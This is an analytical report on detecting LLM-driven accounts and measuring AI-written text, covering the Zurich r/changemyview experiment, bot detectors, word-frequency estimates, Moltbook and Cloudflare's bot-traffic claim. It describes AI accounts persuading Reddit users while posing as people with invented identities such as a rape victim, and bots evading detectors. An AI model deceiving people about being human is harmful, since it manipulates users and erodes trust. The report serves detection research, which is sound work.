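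*The Collective Turing Test* (2025) asked participants to judge whole discussions. Their accuracy improved with length up to eight comments, then fell. They said they looked for signs such as missing sarcasm, too much politeness and too much agreement. Looking for too much agreement would not have helped on r/changemyview, where the rules require direct replies to challenge the original post. Jaidka and Ahmed found disagreement or correction in 93% of the Zurich accounts' comments. In 43%, the comment included a claim to a personal identity or experience, which a reader could easily take as a sign of a real person.

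Compared with human arguments on the forum, the Zurich comments appealed to authority more often and relied more on outside sources than on personal experience. Such a difference can show up across hundreds of comments even if no reader could spot it in one, so it might be more useful for estimating how much of a forum is AI-written than for identifying accounts. But the team's software had picked each comment from 16 candidates for its persuasiveness, so comments from other LLM-driven accounts may differ.

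Groups may be better than individuals at recognizing AI-generated content. *Humans Cannot Detect AI-Generated Media But Communities May -- For Now* (2026) examined r/RealOrAI, a Reddit forum where users decide together whether something is AI-generated. Commenters who mentioned odd voices, distorted anatomy or rendering faults were especially likely to conclude that it was. Accounts that post only text have none of these clues. In the experiment by La Gatta and colleagues, participants did not report almost half of the bots.

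### Consent and the university's response

Users of r/changemyview had not agreed to the experiment, and the forum bans undisclosed AI content. Its moderators said they would have refused permission if the team had asked. According to Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025), the invented identities included a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment* quotes the instructions for the model that profiled users, which included the false claim that those users had given informed consent.

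Casey Fiesler, an information scientist at the University of Colorado, called the Reddit experiment one of the worst violations of research ethics she had seen. Sara Gilbert of Cornell University worried about the forum, which depends on people trusting that they are arguing with other people. The researchers apologised for breaking the rules, but argued that the topic's importance justified doing so and that the study would have been impossible if users had known. That defence is stronger for not telling users than for not telling the moderators and Reddit, who could have agreed to a test without announcing when it would take place.

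The draft cites approval by the university's ethics committee. According to the university, the committee called the study exceptionally challenging and advised the team to justify its approach better, inform participants as much as possible and comply fully with the platform's rules. This advice was not binding. Alpert and Adams add that the team never sought approval when it switched from arguments based on values to replies personalised with guesses about each user.

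The university formally warned the principal investigator. It initially told the moderators that the risks were minimal and that suppressing publication would be disproportionate to the value of the findings. After Reddit threatened legal action, a university spokesperson said that the researchers had decided not to publish and that the committee would adopt a stricter review process and consult online communities before experiments. The researchers also permanently stopped using their data, according to Research Live's *Researchers used Reddit to conduct undisclosed AI-based study*. As a result, the figure of 21 out of 34 still rests on their forum posts, and there is no published log of when and why each account disappeared.

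### Detectors in 2026

Published results for detecting LLM-driven accounts vary widely. *Large Language Models and Social Media Information Integrity* (Xiong, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), a review of 215 papers, cites one test with accuracy above 98% and another in which up to 29.6% of LLM-enhanced bots evaded detection. The tests used different bots under different conditions, so these figures are weak evidence of which detector is better.

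*TRACE-Bot* is among the highest-scoring detectors. It combines the scores from two text detectors with an account's profile and the sequence of its posts, replies and retweets. Its developers trained and tested it on fox8-23, which pairs the 1,140 fox8 accounts with 1,140 humans, and on BotSim-24, which has 1,906 LLM-driven bots from a simulated social network and 1,000 genuine users. It classified 98.46% of the test accounts correctly on fox8-23 and 97.50% on BotSim-24.

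On fox8-23, that amounts to seven mistakes among 456 accounts, including four humans flagged as bots. Even if the same error rates held on a real platform, most of the flagged accounts could be human if LLM-driven accounts were rare. Among 10,000 accounts of which 100 are LLM-driven, the detector would catch 99 and wrongly flag about 174 humans. The false positive rate comes from only 228 humans, so it could plausibly be anywhere from 0.7% to 4.4%, or about 70 to 440 wrongly flagged humans.

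The error rates probably wouldn't hold, though. TRACE-Bot's developers split each dataset at random, so the detector was tested on members of the same botnet it had learned from. They also measured how well it did with some of its inputs removed:

| Information used | Accuracy on fox8-23 | Accuracy on BotSim-24 |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 98.5% | 97.5% |
| Profile only | 98.5% | 99.0% |
| Tweets only | 82.2% | 79.5% |
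| Posting behaviour only | 88.2% | 55.0% |

The profile alone did as well as the full system on one dataset and better on the other. TRACE-Bot's AI text detectors, the part aimed specifically at language models, therefore added nothing to what the profile already revealed. The likely reason in fox8-23 is that the human accounts came from four older datasets, collected years before ChatGPT, while the bots came from a single network whose profiles commonly mentioned cryptocurrency. A classifier could separate the two groups by subject or date without learning anything about LLMs, much as the word "earthquake" separated the accounts in an older dataset.

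Qiao and colleagues trained a detector on 13 older datasets, and it scored 94% on fox8-23. Their test avoids part of this problem because the training data did not include the botnet. However, the human accounts in fox8-23 also came from older datasets, so some of them may have been in the training data.

### Judging an account by its history

If LLMs make text unreliable as evidence, a detector could ignore the text. Katyal (2026), in *Account-history features for social bot detection*, tested this approach on 2,432 Twitter accounts, 43% of them bots. A classifier that used only account details, such as age, follower counts and username structure, reached an AUC of 0.977, where guessing would give 0.5. A text-only classifier reached 0.830, and combining both sets of features gave 0.981.

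Katyal then altered the bots' tweets to have as many links, hashtags and mentions as human tweets. The text classifier's AUC fell from 0.842 to 0.785. When Katyal instead replaced the text measurements with values drawn from human accounts, the AUC fell to 0.466, slightly worse than guessing. Neither change could affect the account-history classifier, because it didn't use the text.

The comparison puts text at a slight disadvantage, because Katyal's text classifier used 12 simple measurements, such as length and number of hashtags, from a profile description and a single tweet. The human accounts were also unusually prominent. Nearly half were verified, and their typical follower count (the geometric mean) was about 9,800, compared with about 175 for the bots. The classifier may have partly learned to recognise well-known people.

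More importantly, the dataset is a snapshot of Twitter from 2017 and 2018, and no LLM wrote any of the altered text. Katyal acknowledges both limits. The bot accounts in this data were nearly three years younger than the human accounts on average, whereas most fox8 accounts were more than seven years old. Katyal notes that operators can acquire old accounts, and suggests looking for sudden changes in behaviour instead. That might work for an account that changes hands, but if someone gradually lets a model take over their own account, its age, followers and username would stay the same.

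### The shortage of confirmed accounts

Katyal explains the lack of a test on real LLM-driven bots by stating that no public dataset of confirmed, manually labelled ones exists. At first sight fox8-23 contradicts this, since it is public and Yang and Menczer describe checking the accounts by hand. But nobody has confirmed the labels. Yang and Menczer inferred them from the refusal messages and the links, and acknowledge that even experts would struggle to recognise the accounts one at a time. *TRACE-Bot* illustrates how such doubts can get lost. Its description of fox8-23 gives the dataset more than 9,000 accounts of LLM-generated content, which is the size of Yang and Menczer's original search results, most of them probably human. (Its experiments use the correct 1,140.)

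The available collections each lack something that a test of detectors would need:

| Collection | LLM-driven accounts | Basis for the label | Setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| fox8-23 | 1,140 | Refusal messages and shared links | Twitter, one botnet |
| BotSim-24 | 1,906 | Researchers created the bots | Simulation |
| Zurich archive | 33 | The operators disclosed them | Reddit, one team |

The Zurich accounts have the most reliable labels of any accounts active on a real platform, but there are only 33, and a detector trained on them might learn to recognise only that team's software. Getting more labels of this quality would require other operators to disclose their accounts, or researchers to run new ones with the platform's permission.

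## Estimating machine-written text in bulk

Researchers have few confirmed LLM-driven accounts to study, but they can produce any amount of AI-written text by prompting a model. They also have plenty of human text from before ChatGPT's release in November 2022. With samples of both, they can estimate the share of AI-written text in a large collection without classifying individual texts.

### Solving for the share

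The method treats the collection as a mixture. If AI wrote a share *a* of the texts, the frequency of any word in the collection is

observed frequency = (1 − a) × human frequency + a × AI frequency

and so

a = (observed frequency − human frequency) / (AI frequency − human frequency)

Suppose a marker word appears in 1% of human posts, 6% of AI posts and 2% of the posts observed. Then the AI share of posts is a = (2 − 1) / (6 − 1), or 20%. The word would be a poor way to identify individual AI posts, because 94% of them don't contain it and 40% of the posts that contain it are written by humans.

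The algebra is the same as in the correction for classifier errors and is just as sensitive to wrong inputs. If human use of the word has risen to 1.5% since the human sample was collected, the true share is only (2 − 1.5) / (6 − 1.5), or 11%. Models also change, and if newer ones use the word in only 3% of posts, a true share of 20% would give an observed frequency of 1.4%. An analyst who still assumed 6% would then report a share of 8%.

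Liang, Izzo and colleagues (2024), in *Monitoring AI-Modified Content at Scale*, applied the idea to peer reviews for AI conferences, using all adjectives instead of a single word. Their human frequencies came from reviews for the 2018 to 2022 editions of ICLR, a machine learning conference. For the AI frequencies, they gave an LLM the papers and the review instructions and had it write reviews. They then calculated how probable each sentence's combination of adjectives was in human text (P) and in AI text (Q), and chose the value of *a* that maximised

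sum over all sentences of log[(1 − a) × P + a × Q]

The researchers tested the method on mixes of human and AI reviews in known proportions, from 0% to 25% AI. The estimates were within 2.4 percentage points of the truth, even for conferences whose reviews hadn't been used to calculate the human frequencies. The best ordinary detector they tried was off by as much as 11.2 points.

In real peer reviews at ICLR, the estimated share of sentences that AI had substantially modified rose from 1.6% to 10.6% after ChatGPT's release. The share was 16.9% at EMNLP, a conference on language technology, and did not rise significantly at the Nature journals. A study covered by Futurism used the same approach outside science and estimated that AI had at least partly written about 18% of consumers' financial complaints and 14% of UN press releases.

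The validation shows that the method works when the reference texts are right. In *LLM-Generated or Human-Written?*, Elazar and Antoniak (2026) found a case where they weren't. The researchers ran the method on computer science papers posted to the preprint server arXiv from 2020 to 2022, almost all from before ChatGPT. It estimated that AI had written 13.1% of the review papers, which mostly summarise earlier research, and 1.9% of the rest. Anyone who had applied the method only to recent papers would have mistaken much of this error for AI use.

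Elazar and Antoniak corrected for these false positives and compared the results with those of Pangram, a commercial detector that had flagged none of the older papers. For review papers, the word-based estimate was 12.9% in 2023, above Pangram's 7.4%, but by 2025 it was 28.2%, well below Pangram's 43.3%. This may be because the word frequencies reflect the writing of early models. *Do LLMs Favor LLMs?* (2026) still used frequencies that Liang and colleagues had calculated from abstracts published before November 2023 and AI paraphrases of them.

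### Excess vocabulary

In *Delving into ChatGPT usage in academic writing through excess vocabulary*, Kobak, González-Márquez and colleagues (2024) used no AI reference texts. They adapted their method from studies of excess deaths during the pandemic, which compare actual deaths with the number expected from earlier years. Using 14.4 million abstracts from the biomedical database PubMed, they projected each word's 2021–2022 trend to 2024 and compared the forecast with the word's actual frequency. "Delves" was 28 times as common as expected. The share of abstracts containing "potential" was 4.5 percentage points higher than expected.

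Such a gap gives a minimum for the AI share. The mixture formula can be rearranged as

observed frequency − human frequency = a × (AI frequency − human frequency)

No word appears in more than 100% of AI texts, so the bracket can't exceed 1, and *a* must be at least as large as the gap. In the marker-word example, the gap is one percentage point, so the method would give "at least 1%" when the true share is 20%.

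To raise the minimum estimate, Kobak and colleagues counted abstracts that contained any of 222 fairly rare style words, which gave a gap of 11.1 points. A separate list of ten common words gave 11.0. They concluded that LLMs had processed at least 10% of abstracts in 2024. The two estimates are only partly independent, although they call the second an independent confirmation, because both use the same abstracts and the same assumption about how human writing would have developed.

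The better evidence comes from repeating the analysis for earlier years. Between 2013 and 2019, no word exceeded its forecast by more than one point. Some words did during the pandemic, but nearly all of them related to subject matter, such as "respiratory". The words that did so in 2024 were nearly all stylistic, and two-thirds were verbs.

The minimum can be far below the true share. *An LLM-Associated Register Shift in Korean Journal Abstracts* (2026) found that the minimum rose from 7.8% in 2024 to 33.0% in 2026. The study also included abstracts written by models. The marker that a GPT model used most, the Korean for "in particular", appeared in 47% of its abstracts. Even if that model had written every abstract in the journals, this word alone would have given a minimum of at most 47%.

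Asking an LLM for words typical of its writing is an unreliable way to choose which ones to count. *Have LLM-associated terms increased in article full texts in all fields?* (2026) tested 80 terms in articles from the publisher MDPI. "Underscores" rose from 0.8% of articles in 2021 to 22.8% in 2025, but "moreover" and "furthermore", which ChatGPT had listed as typical of LLMs, became less common.

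### Counting flagged posts on social platforms

Most estimates for social platforms come from running a detector on every post and counting the flags. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Are We in the AI-Generated Text World Already?*, did this for about 2.4 million Medium articles, Quora answers and Reddit comments. They trained their detector partly on human posts from the same three platforms, written before 2022, and AI versions of those posts. It wrongly flagged 1.4% to 1.8% of human texts, depending on the platform.

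On Medium, the flagged share rose from 1.8% in January 2022 to 37% in October 2024. On Quora, it peaked at 39% in August 2023 and then fell by about half, although the paper's abstract mentions only the rise to the peak. On Reddit, it rose from 1.3% to 2.5% by July 2024.

False positives hardly affect the figure for Medium, but they could account for most of Reddit's. Sun and colleagues measured a false positive rate of 1.7% on Reddit. If the detector caught nearly all AI text, correcting for that rate lowers Reddit's figure to about 0.8%. With a false positive rate of 1.3%, the share the detector flagged on Reddit before ChatGPT's release, the figure would be 1.2%.

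In 2026, Pangram published newer figures from its browser extension, which checks posts as people scroll past them. PPC Land reports a sample of 1,002,627 posts of at least 50 words, from users who agreed to share their data. The Decoder reproduces the shares of posts that Pangram classified as fully AI-generated between April and June. The table compares them with the last figures from Sun and colleagues.

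| Platform | Sun and colleagues, 2024 | Pangram, 50–250 words, 2026 | Pangram, over 250 words, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LinkedIn | – | 30% | 41% |
| Medium | 37% | 28% | 31% |
| X | – | 9% | 29% |
| Quora | about 20% | – | – |
| Substack | – | 12% | 10% |
| Reddit | 2.5% | 3% | 13% |

Pangram, which sells AI-text detectors, claims a false positive rate of 0.01%. The company has an interest in reporting a low rate, but some outside evidence supports the claim. Visokay and colleagues ran a later version of the detector on 20,100 web pages from before 2022, and it flagged two.

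The bigger problem is the sample, which 404 Media explains consists of posts that users of the extension happened to scroll through. People who install an AI detector are probably not typical users, and the platforms' algorithms choose much of what they see. The shares of machine-written posts in their feeds could be quite different from the shares among all posts.

### Why estimates for one platform differ

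The apparent decline in AI text on Medium in the table is very weak evidence of a trend, because the two sources measured different things. Sun and colleagues had trained their detector to flag human articles that a model had polished, whereas Pangram's figures cover only text it considered fully AI-generated. They also drew their samples in different ways.

LinkedIn has a similar discrepancy. InsideHook's *Does LinkedIn Have a Generative AI Problem?* reports that Originality AI, another detection company, classified at least 54% of English posts as likely AI-generated. The company's sample had just over 8,500 posts going back to 2018, so it can't have contained many from any one month.

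A detector's error rate also depends on whether partly AI-written text is counted. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) tested detectors on application essays from before ChatGPT. One detector, GPTZero, had a very low false positive rate, but it rose about tenfold when the researchers counted "mixed" verdicts as AI use and accepted less confident ones.

Estimates for Reddit depend heavily on the length of the text and the choice of forum. La Cava, Aiello and Tagarelli (2025), in *Machines in the Crowd?*, studied 51 forums from 2022 to 2024 and kept only comments of at least 250 tokens, about a quarter of the total. To limit false positives, they counted a comment as AI-written only if their detector, Fast-DetectGPT, gave it a probability of at least 99%. They describe AI text as marginal on Reddit overall. Its share reached 8.5% on r/teenagers in February 2023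 but never exceeded 1.3% on r/politics. The peaks they list for each type of forum all fall in 2023, which may be because people lost interest after trying ChatGPT or because the detector was worse at recognising newer models.

Ibrahim and Zaki (2026), in *Informational Help-Seeking on Reddit Did Not Decline After ChatGPT*, found that Fast-DetectGPT couldn't reliably tell AI comments from human ones, and added a second detector when they analysed comments. Those comments could be as short as 200 characters, so this is only a weak reason to doubt the results of La Cava and colleagues.

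Ibrahim and Zaki compared how much the average detector score changed in 26 advice forums and 90 hobby forums between the period before ChatGPT and 2024–25, without labelling any individual posts. Their method is the mixture formula with an average score in place of a word frequency. Dividing the difference between the two groups' changes by the gap between typical AI and human scores gives the difference in how much their AI shares grew. The AI share of posts grew by 2 to 3 percentage points more in the advice forums, depending on which of four LLMs supplied the AI scores. Comments showed no such difference.

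This comparison cancels out any constant bias in the detector and any change in human style that affects both groups equally. But it doesn't measure the total amount of AI-written text. If AI had written an extra 20% of posts in both groups, Ibrahim and Zaki would have found no difference.

### The open web

Visokay and colleagues corrected their whole-web estimate of 24% for detector errors, and their checks show why a raw count would have been unreliable. They set their main detector, a free version of Pangram's, to flag 1% of human text in standard test collections. On real pages from before 2022, it flagged 4.5% of those in English only and 28.5% of those in English and another language. The researchers suspect that page templates triggered the detector.

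The detector's sensitivity varied just as much. It caught about 72% of fully AI-generated English text and 36% of AI text in other languages. It did far better on a collection from the same source as its training data. Visokay and colleagues left out the results from that collection because including them would have lowered their estimate by about a fifth.

The Pew Research Center ran the same free detector with a different threshold and got an uncorrected estimate of 10% for English pages, far below Visokay and colleagues' 32.8%. At Pew's threshold, the detector flagged about 1% of pages from before ChatGPT. If 32.8% of the pages Pew tested were AI-written, the detector caught only about 28% of them. That seems low, so part of the gap is probably because the two teams included different pages.

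Estimates for new pages are higher. Pew found signs of AI in 35% of pages dated after its release, but only 10–15% of pages carry a date. For *AI Now Writes as Many Online Articles as Humans*, Graphite ran three detectors on 55,400 English articles that had both a date and a type of markup that identifies articles to search engines. Commercial publishers probably use this markup more than other sites do. Axios' *AI hasn't overtaken human writers online* (2026) reports Graphite's finding that the share of new articles that are mainly AI-generated has stayed at about half since early 2025.

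Visokay and colleagues, by contrast, found that growth had sped up, from 4.6 percentage points a year before January 2025 to 8.1 afterwards. Both findings could be correct. Visokay and colleagues count all existing pages, and the machine-written share of those can keep rising as new pages replace old ones, even if the share among new articles stays at half.

### Assistants, agents and changing human style

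None of these methods can tell an agent's post from one that a person wrote with a chatbot's help. When Liang and colleagues had an LLM expand outlines of human reviews into full reviews, their method counted nearly all of the resulting text as AI-written. Reviews that ChatGPT had only proofread barely raised the estimate. They stress that their figures aren't direct evidence that reviewers had ChatGPT write reviews from scratch.

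An accurate estimate of AI text would still set an upper limit on how much agents wrote. If AI produced 3% of Reddit's medium-length posts, agents can't have written more than 3% of them, and probably wrote far fewer. The limit doesn't hold if agents' operators make the text hard to detect, and Pangram's figures don't cover posts under 50 words. It also applies to posts, not accounts. La Cava and colleagues found that a small fraction of users often produced much of the AI text.

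A harder problem is that people may be starting to write like the models. *Have Large Language Models Enhanced the Way Civil & Environmental Engineers Write?* (2026) found that the variety of words in engineering abstracts had been falling for years, then departed from that trend in 2024 and 2025. This happened even in abstracts the study had not classified as LLM-influenced, so either the study missed some AI use or the engineers' own writing had changed.

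*Em-ergence of the em-dash* (2026) found the same ambiguity in medical preprints. Papers that declared AI use in 2025 were more likely to contain the em dashes that LLMs tend to use. But papers that explicitly denied using AI did not have fewer em dashes than papers that said nothing, though only 57 papers denied it. Fewer would be expected, because some of the papers that said nothing presumably involved undisclosed AI use.

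Researchers who defend these estimates cite the timing of the increases and the detectors' results on text from before 2022, which show how often a detector wrongly flags human writing of the same kind. This defense is convincing for large increases. The share of Medium articles that Sun and colleagues' detector flagged jumped from about 2% to 10% in December 2022, the month after ChatGPT's release, and human style doesn't change that fast. But a slight shift in how people write could explain the increase on Reddit, which was only about one percentage point in total.

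The way people write changes, so old text also becomes a weaker control every year. Visokay and colleagues let the error rates in their model shift after 2021, but they had no large sample of recent human writing to measure the shift. One of their test collections includes 95 texts that recruited writers produced without AI. Even if a detector flagged none of the 95, its false positive rate could be as high as 3%, which is more than the machine-written share that Sun and colleagues reported for Reddit.

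## Moltbook: a network for agents where humans were the hidden group

Moltbook is a Reddit-style forum that Matt Schlicht opened on 28 January 2026 for AI agents only. People may read it but are not supposed to post, so every account appears to be an agent. It is unclear how many of the posts people wrote or told an agent to write. This is the reverse of the problem on Twitter and Reddit, where LLM-driven accounts pass as people. The uncertainty mattered because posts about machine consciousness, a crustacean-themed religion and the end of humanity drew worldwide press coverage within days.

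### How an agent joined

Most agents on the site ran on OpenClaw, free software that lets an LLM carry out tasks on its owner's computer. *Form Without Function* (Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues, 2026) describes how these agents joined. An agent registered with a single request and no proof of identity, and its owner then confirmed it by email and with a post on X. After that, OpenClaw woke the agent on a schedule, called the heartbeat. Each time, the agent fetched a checklist from Moltbook with instructions to read the feed and consider commenting or posting.

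The confirmation showed that somebody controlled an X account, but not that a language model controlled the Moltbook account. Anyone with an account's secret key could post through it with an ordinary web request. According to *Hacking Moltbook*, a report by the security firm Wiz, the site had no way to check whether an agent was "just a human with a script". Wiz also found that anyone on the internet could read the keys and edit posts until the site fixed its database on 1 February. Some posts from the first days may therefore not have come from the account's owner.

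In February, Moltbook added a puzzle that an agent had to solve before its post became visible. 10a Labs (2026) points out in *When Agents Talk* that people could solve it by hand or get an LLM to do it. Even a cryptographic signature could prove only which key signed a post, not who chose the words.

### 1.5 million registrations and 17,000 owners

Wiz found 1.5 million registered agents in the database and about 17,000 human owners, or 88 agents per owner. The site didn't limit registrations, so one person with a simple program could have created millions. Wiz concluded that the network was "largely humans operating fleets of bots", and Fortune (2026) repeated the line.

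The number of owners doesn't show how autonomous the agents were, because every OpenClaw agent has an owner, even a highly autonomous one. The average of 88 agents per owner is also a poor guide to the typical owner, because a few people who registered agents in bulk could account for most of the total. Li (2026), in *The Moltbook Illusion*, identified 18,651 owners in data covering 55,932 agents with at least one post or comment. If the list of owners is complete, that is about three agents each.

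Far fewer agents were active than registered:

| Count | Period in 2026 | Agents |
|---|---|---|
| Registered (Wiz) | End of January | 1.5 million |
| Posted or commented (Li) | 27 January to 10 February | 55,932 |
| Posted at least five times (Li) | 27 January to 10 February | 9,838 |
| Posted (Zerhoudi and colleagues) | 27 January to 9 March | 120,811 |
| Active on a single day (Zerhoudi and colleagues) | Early February | Over 15,000 |

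At most 4% of Moltbook's registered agents had posted or commented by 10 February. Zerhoudi and colleagues found that 92.7% of agents with at least five posts or comments had become inactive at least two days before the study's data ended. In June, the site listed 2.9 million registered agents but only about 207,000 that a human had verified.

### Telling people from agents by the clock

Li tried to identify human involvement from the times of posts. At first, Moltbook's instructions had agents check the site every four hours or more. Li reasoned that an agent left to itself would post at fairly even intervals, whereas a person could order a post at any time. The study measured this with

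coefficient of variation = standard deviation of the intervals between posts / mean interval

Suppose two agents each post every four hours on average. If the first has intervals of 3, 4, 5 and 4 hours, its coefficient is about 0.2. If the second has intervals of 1, 1, 1 and 13 hours, its coefficient is 1.3. Li calculated the coefficient for every agent with at least five posts:

| Coefficient | Li's class | Agents | Share |
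|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.3 | Very regular | 584 | 5.9% |
| 0.3–0.5 | Regular | 926 | 9.4% |
| 0.5–1.0 | Mixed | 2,941 | 29.9% |
| 1.0–2.0 | Irregular | 3,722 | 37.8% |
| Above 2.0 | Very irregular | 1,665 | 16.9% |

Li treated the first two classes, 15.3% of the classified agents, as autonomous and the last two, 54.8%, as human-influenced. 10a Labs later cited this as an estimate that a majority of active accounts may involve human influence. But 82% of the agents in Li's data had posted too rarely to classify, so those treated as human-influenced made up less than 10% of the total.

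The result also depends on the period studied. In three-day windows, the autonomous share was 9.2% just before the site's shutdown in early February, 47.9% just after it, and 39.3% a few days later. Li found that some agents that looked regular over ten days looked irregular over fourteen.

### Other causes of irregular posting

The heartbeat determines when an agent wakes, but the agent may decide not to post. If it posts at each heartbeat with probability p, independently of earlier decisions, the coefficient of variation is

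√(1 − p)

Even if no person ever intervened, an agent that posted at half its heartbeats would have a coefficient of 0.71, which Li classes as mixed. It would have to post at more than three-quarters of its heartbeats to be classed as autonomous.

Missing posts make an agent seem less regular than it was, just as skipped heartbeats do. Li describes the collection of 226,938 posts over two weeks as exhaustive, but *The Moltbook Observatory Archive* (2026) reports 371,085 for 9 February alone, so Li's data may be missing some of an agent's posts.

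The schedule changed during the study. Zerhoudi and colleagues compared archived copies of Moltbook's instructions and found that the interval between checks fell from four hours to 30 minutes on 5 February. An agent that posted 20 times at intervals of exactly four hours and then 80 times at intervals of exactly 30 minutes would have a coefficient of about 1.2. Li's method would classify it as human-influenced, even though it had followed its instructions exactly.

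Zerhoudi and colleagues also measured the regularity of the 100 busiest agents still active in March. They classed 99 as irregular, but most of these left less than four minutes between actions, and the busiest had a median interval of 0.012 seconds, which is too fast for any person. This shows that automated accounts can be highly irregular, although it isn't a direct test of Li's classes because the analysis included comments and used a lower cut-off of 0.7.

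Some irregular accounts may not have involved a language model. Li found a cluster of 118 identical posts that began "Karma for Karma", all from very irregular accounts. 10a Labs traced 5,295 posts with this slogan to two accounts with nearly the same name, and 4,999 of them appeared within one minute. That looks like a script repeating a fixed message. Li's label "human-influenced" is accurate in that somebody wrote the script, but it groups a spam program with a person who occasionally prompts an agent.

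Very short intervals between comments can rule out typing by hand. Lewis (2026), in *Autoreflection*, found that an agent called Dominus posted a 601-character comment 0.43 seconds after its previous one. Lewis argues that such timing in three case studies rules out human puppeteers. The timing shows that software sent the comments, but a person could still have told the software what to say.

### The shutdown as a test

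Li had no posts of known origin, so validated the method with a natural experiment. After the security breach, Moltbook went offline and cancelled every agent's key, so owners had to reconnect their agents by hand. Li reports that 87.7% of the authors who posted in the first six hours after the restart on 3 February had irregular timing, compared with 36.9% overall. Li interprets this to mean that agents people were actively directing came back first, which would confirm that irregular timing reflects human involvement.

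The shutdown could have produced this result by itself. If an agent posts exactly every four hours for 20 intervals but has one 48-hour gap while the site is down, its coefficient is just over 1.5, well into the irregular class. Li describes removing intervals under one second but doesn't mention removing the gap left by the shutdown. Unless the analysis excluded that gap, agents that had posted before the shutdown and returned promptly would tend to look irregular, whoever ran them.

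The paper also contradicts itself about the restart. Li says the autonomous share rose to 47.9% afterward because heartbeat-driven agents needed no manual reconfiguration and resumed before human operators did, but says elsewhere that all agents needed new keys. The comparison figure of 36.9% also doesn't match the 54.8% in the main results, perhaps because it comes from an earlier version of the study.

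The length of the shutdown is uncertain. Li puts it at 44 hours, but the start and end times in the paper are 68 hours apart. 10a Labs recorded spam posts more than three hours after Li's start time, and Li's data includes comments from 2 February, when the site was supposedly offline. Li acknowledges that the study was done in under three weeks with extensive help from AI tools and may contain errors.

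Two further checks did not support the method. Li expected irregular posting to be associated with signs of human influence, such as promotional language and the type of X account that owned the agent, but found almost no association (Cramér's V, which runs from 0 to 1, was 0.04 for each). Li concludes that timing and content capture different kinds of human influence. That is possible, but the same result would appear if timing were a poor indicator of human influence.

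This weakens Li's best-known conclusion, that people were behind the viral posts. Li traced six themes, including consciousness and the religion, to the first account that posted about each, and found that none came from a clearly autonomous agent. But Li could classify only four of the six accounts by timing. Since 15.3% of classified agents counted as autonomous, a random set of four would include no autonomous agents about half the time. Li also notes that anti-human posts became seven times rarer after the restart, which fits the idea that people had been prompting them. But the phrase "my human" also became four times rarer, though Li attributes its popularity to suggestions in Moltbook's instructions.

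A better test would use agents whose operators are known. *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks* (2026) describes agents that researchers ran themselves on Moltbook, with a session every 20 minutes. When server problems or rate limits interrupted sessions, the researchers restarted them by hand, occasionally at a different frequency. Applying Li's method to such agents would show how often it misclassifies technical problems as human prompting. The test would also need a matching group of accounts whose posts people had ordered or written.

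### How other researchers treated the accounts

Many studies of Moltbook assume that its users are agents. *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (2026) calls it an "AI-only society", and *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (2026) describes it as populated exclusively by AI agents. The latter finds that activity there follows many of the same statistical patterns as activity in human communities. If people or simple scripts ran some of the busiest accounts, they might account for part of that similarity.

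Other studies are more careful. *The Platform Is Mostly Not a Platform* (2026) notes that human participation "is not restricted", and *Frame Entrepreneurs in an AI Agent Community* (2026) says its authors did not check whether all the accounts were non-human. 10a Labs argues that the question doesn't matter for its work on malicious posts, since a harmful instruction is dangerous whoever wrote it. That is reasonable for a study of security risks, but not for a study of how agents behave when left alone.

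Moltbook kept going after 6 February, although Li wrote that it had largely wound down by then. Meta bought the site in March. *The Moltbook Observatory Archive* gives a median of 20,421 posts a day for March and April. By October, the revised version of *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* covered more than 4 million posts from about 185,000 active agents. None of these studies provides a reliable figure for the share of posts that people wrote.

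### Degrees of human direction

Such a figure would also depend on what counts as human. 10a Labs describes the agents as having "delegated agency". Their owners write files that set an agent's personality, beliefs, subjects and posting rules, and the model acts within them. Some owners probably specify almost everything, while others leave many of these choices to the agent.

The platform also directs agents. Around 1 March, Moltbook used a new checklist to instruct them not to post just because time had passed, and Zerhoudi and colleagues found that posts per day fell by 48%. Owners didn't have to do anything, because their agents fetched the new instructions automatically.

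Human direction can therefore take several forms, and posting times reveal only some of them:

| What the owner does | Who chooses the topic | Who writes the words | Likely timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sets a general personality and leaves the agent alone | Model | Model | Follows the heartbeat |
| Tells the agent to promote one cryptocurrency at every heartbeat | Owner | Model | Very regular |
| Occasionally asks for a post about consciousness | Owner | Model | Irregular |
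| Writes posts and has the agent publish them | Owner | Owner | Irregular |
| Runs a script that posts a fixed slogan | Owner | Owner | Regular or in bursts |

Li's method would probably class the cryptocurrency agent as autonomous and the one that gets occasional requests as human-influenced, even though the first agent's owner determines the subject of every post and the second's may determine only a few. Timing can show when somebody intervened, but an owner who writes detailed instructions in advance may never need to intervene. A yes/no label hides this difference, so a count of autonomous agents should state whether the timing, topic or wording of posts was left to the model.

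## Cloudflare's claim that bots overtook humans on the web

Every agent on Moltbook had an account, but the activity of agents that only read web pages shows up mainly in server logs. Cloudflare sees an unusually large share of that activity because it handles traffic for millions of websites, averaging more than 81 million requests a second. On 3 June 2026, its chief executive, Matthew Prince, wrote on X that bots had "passed human traffic online for the first time in the Internet's history". He attributed this to fast-growing "agentic traffic" and said he had expected it to happen in 2027. Tom's Hardware's *‘Bots have now passed human traffic online,’ Cloudflare boss laments* (2026) reports a split of 57.5% bots and 42.5% humans on Cloudflare Radar, the company's public statistics site.

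The 57.5% figure reasonably describes one kind of request on Cloudflare's network. But the company's own data for 2025 conflicts with its claim that bots had overtaken humans for the first time, and there is little evidence that agents made most of the requests.

### Which requests Cloudflare counted

The chart Prince cited counts only requests for HTML, the format of the web page itself, according to the definition Affiverse quotes. Opening a news article takes one request for the page and usually many others for its images, scripts and fonts. Cloudflare (2026) added the option to filter the chart by content type on 20 May, two weeks before his post.

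Cloudflare gives requests a bot score from 1 to 99. According to Cloudflare's *Bot classes*, Radar treats scores of 1 to 29 as likely automated and scores of 30 or more as likely human. According to Pope's *Introducing Adaptive Intelligence*, the score combines machine learning, checks on behaviour and on the visitor's browser, hand-written rules, and a list of known bots such as search engines. The automated class therefore mixes search engines, price scrapers, password-guessing attacks and AI agents.

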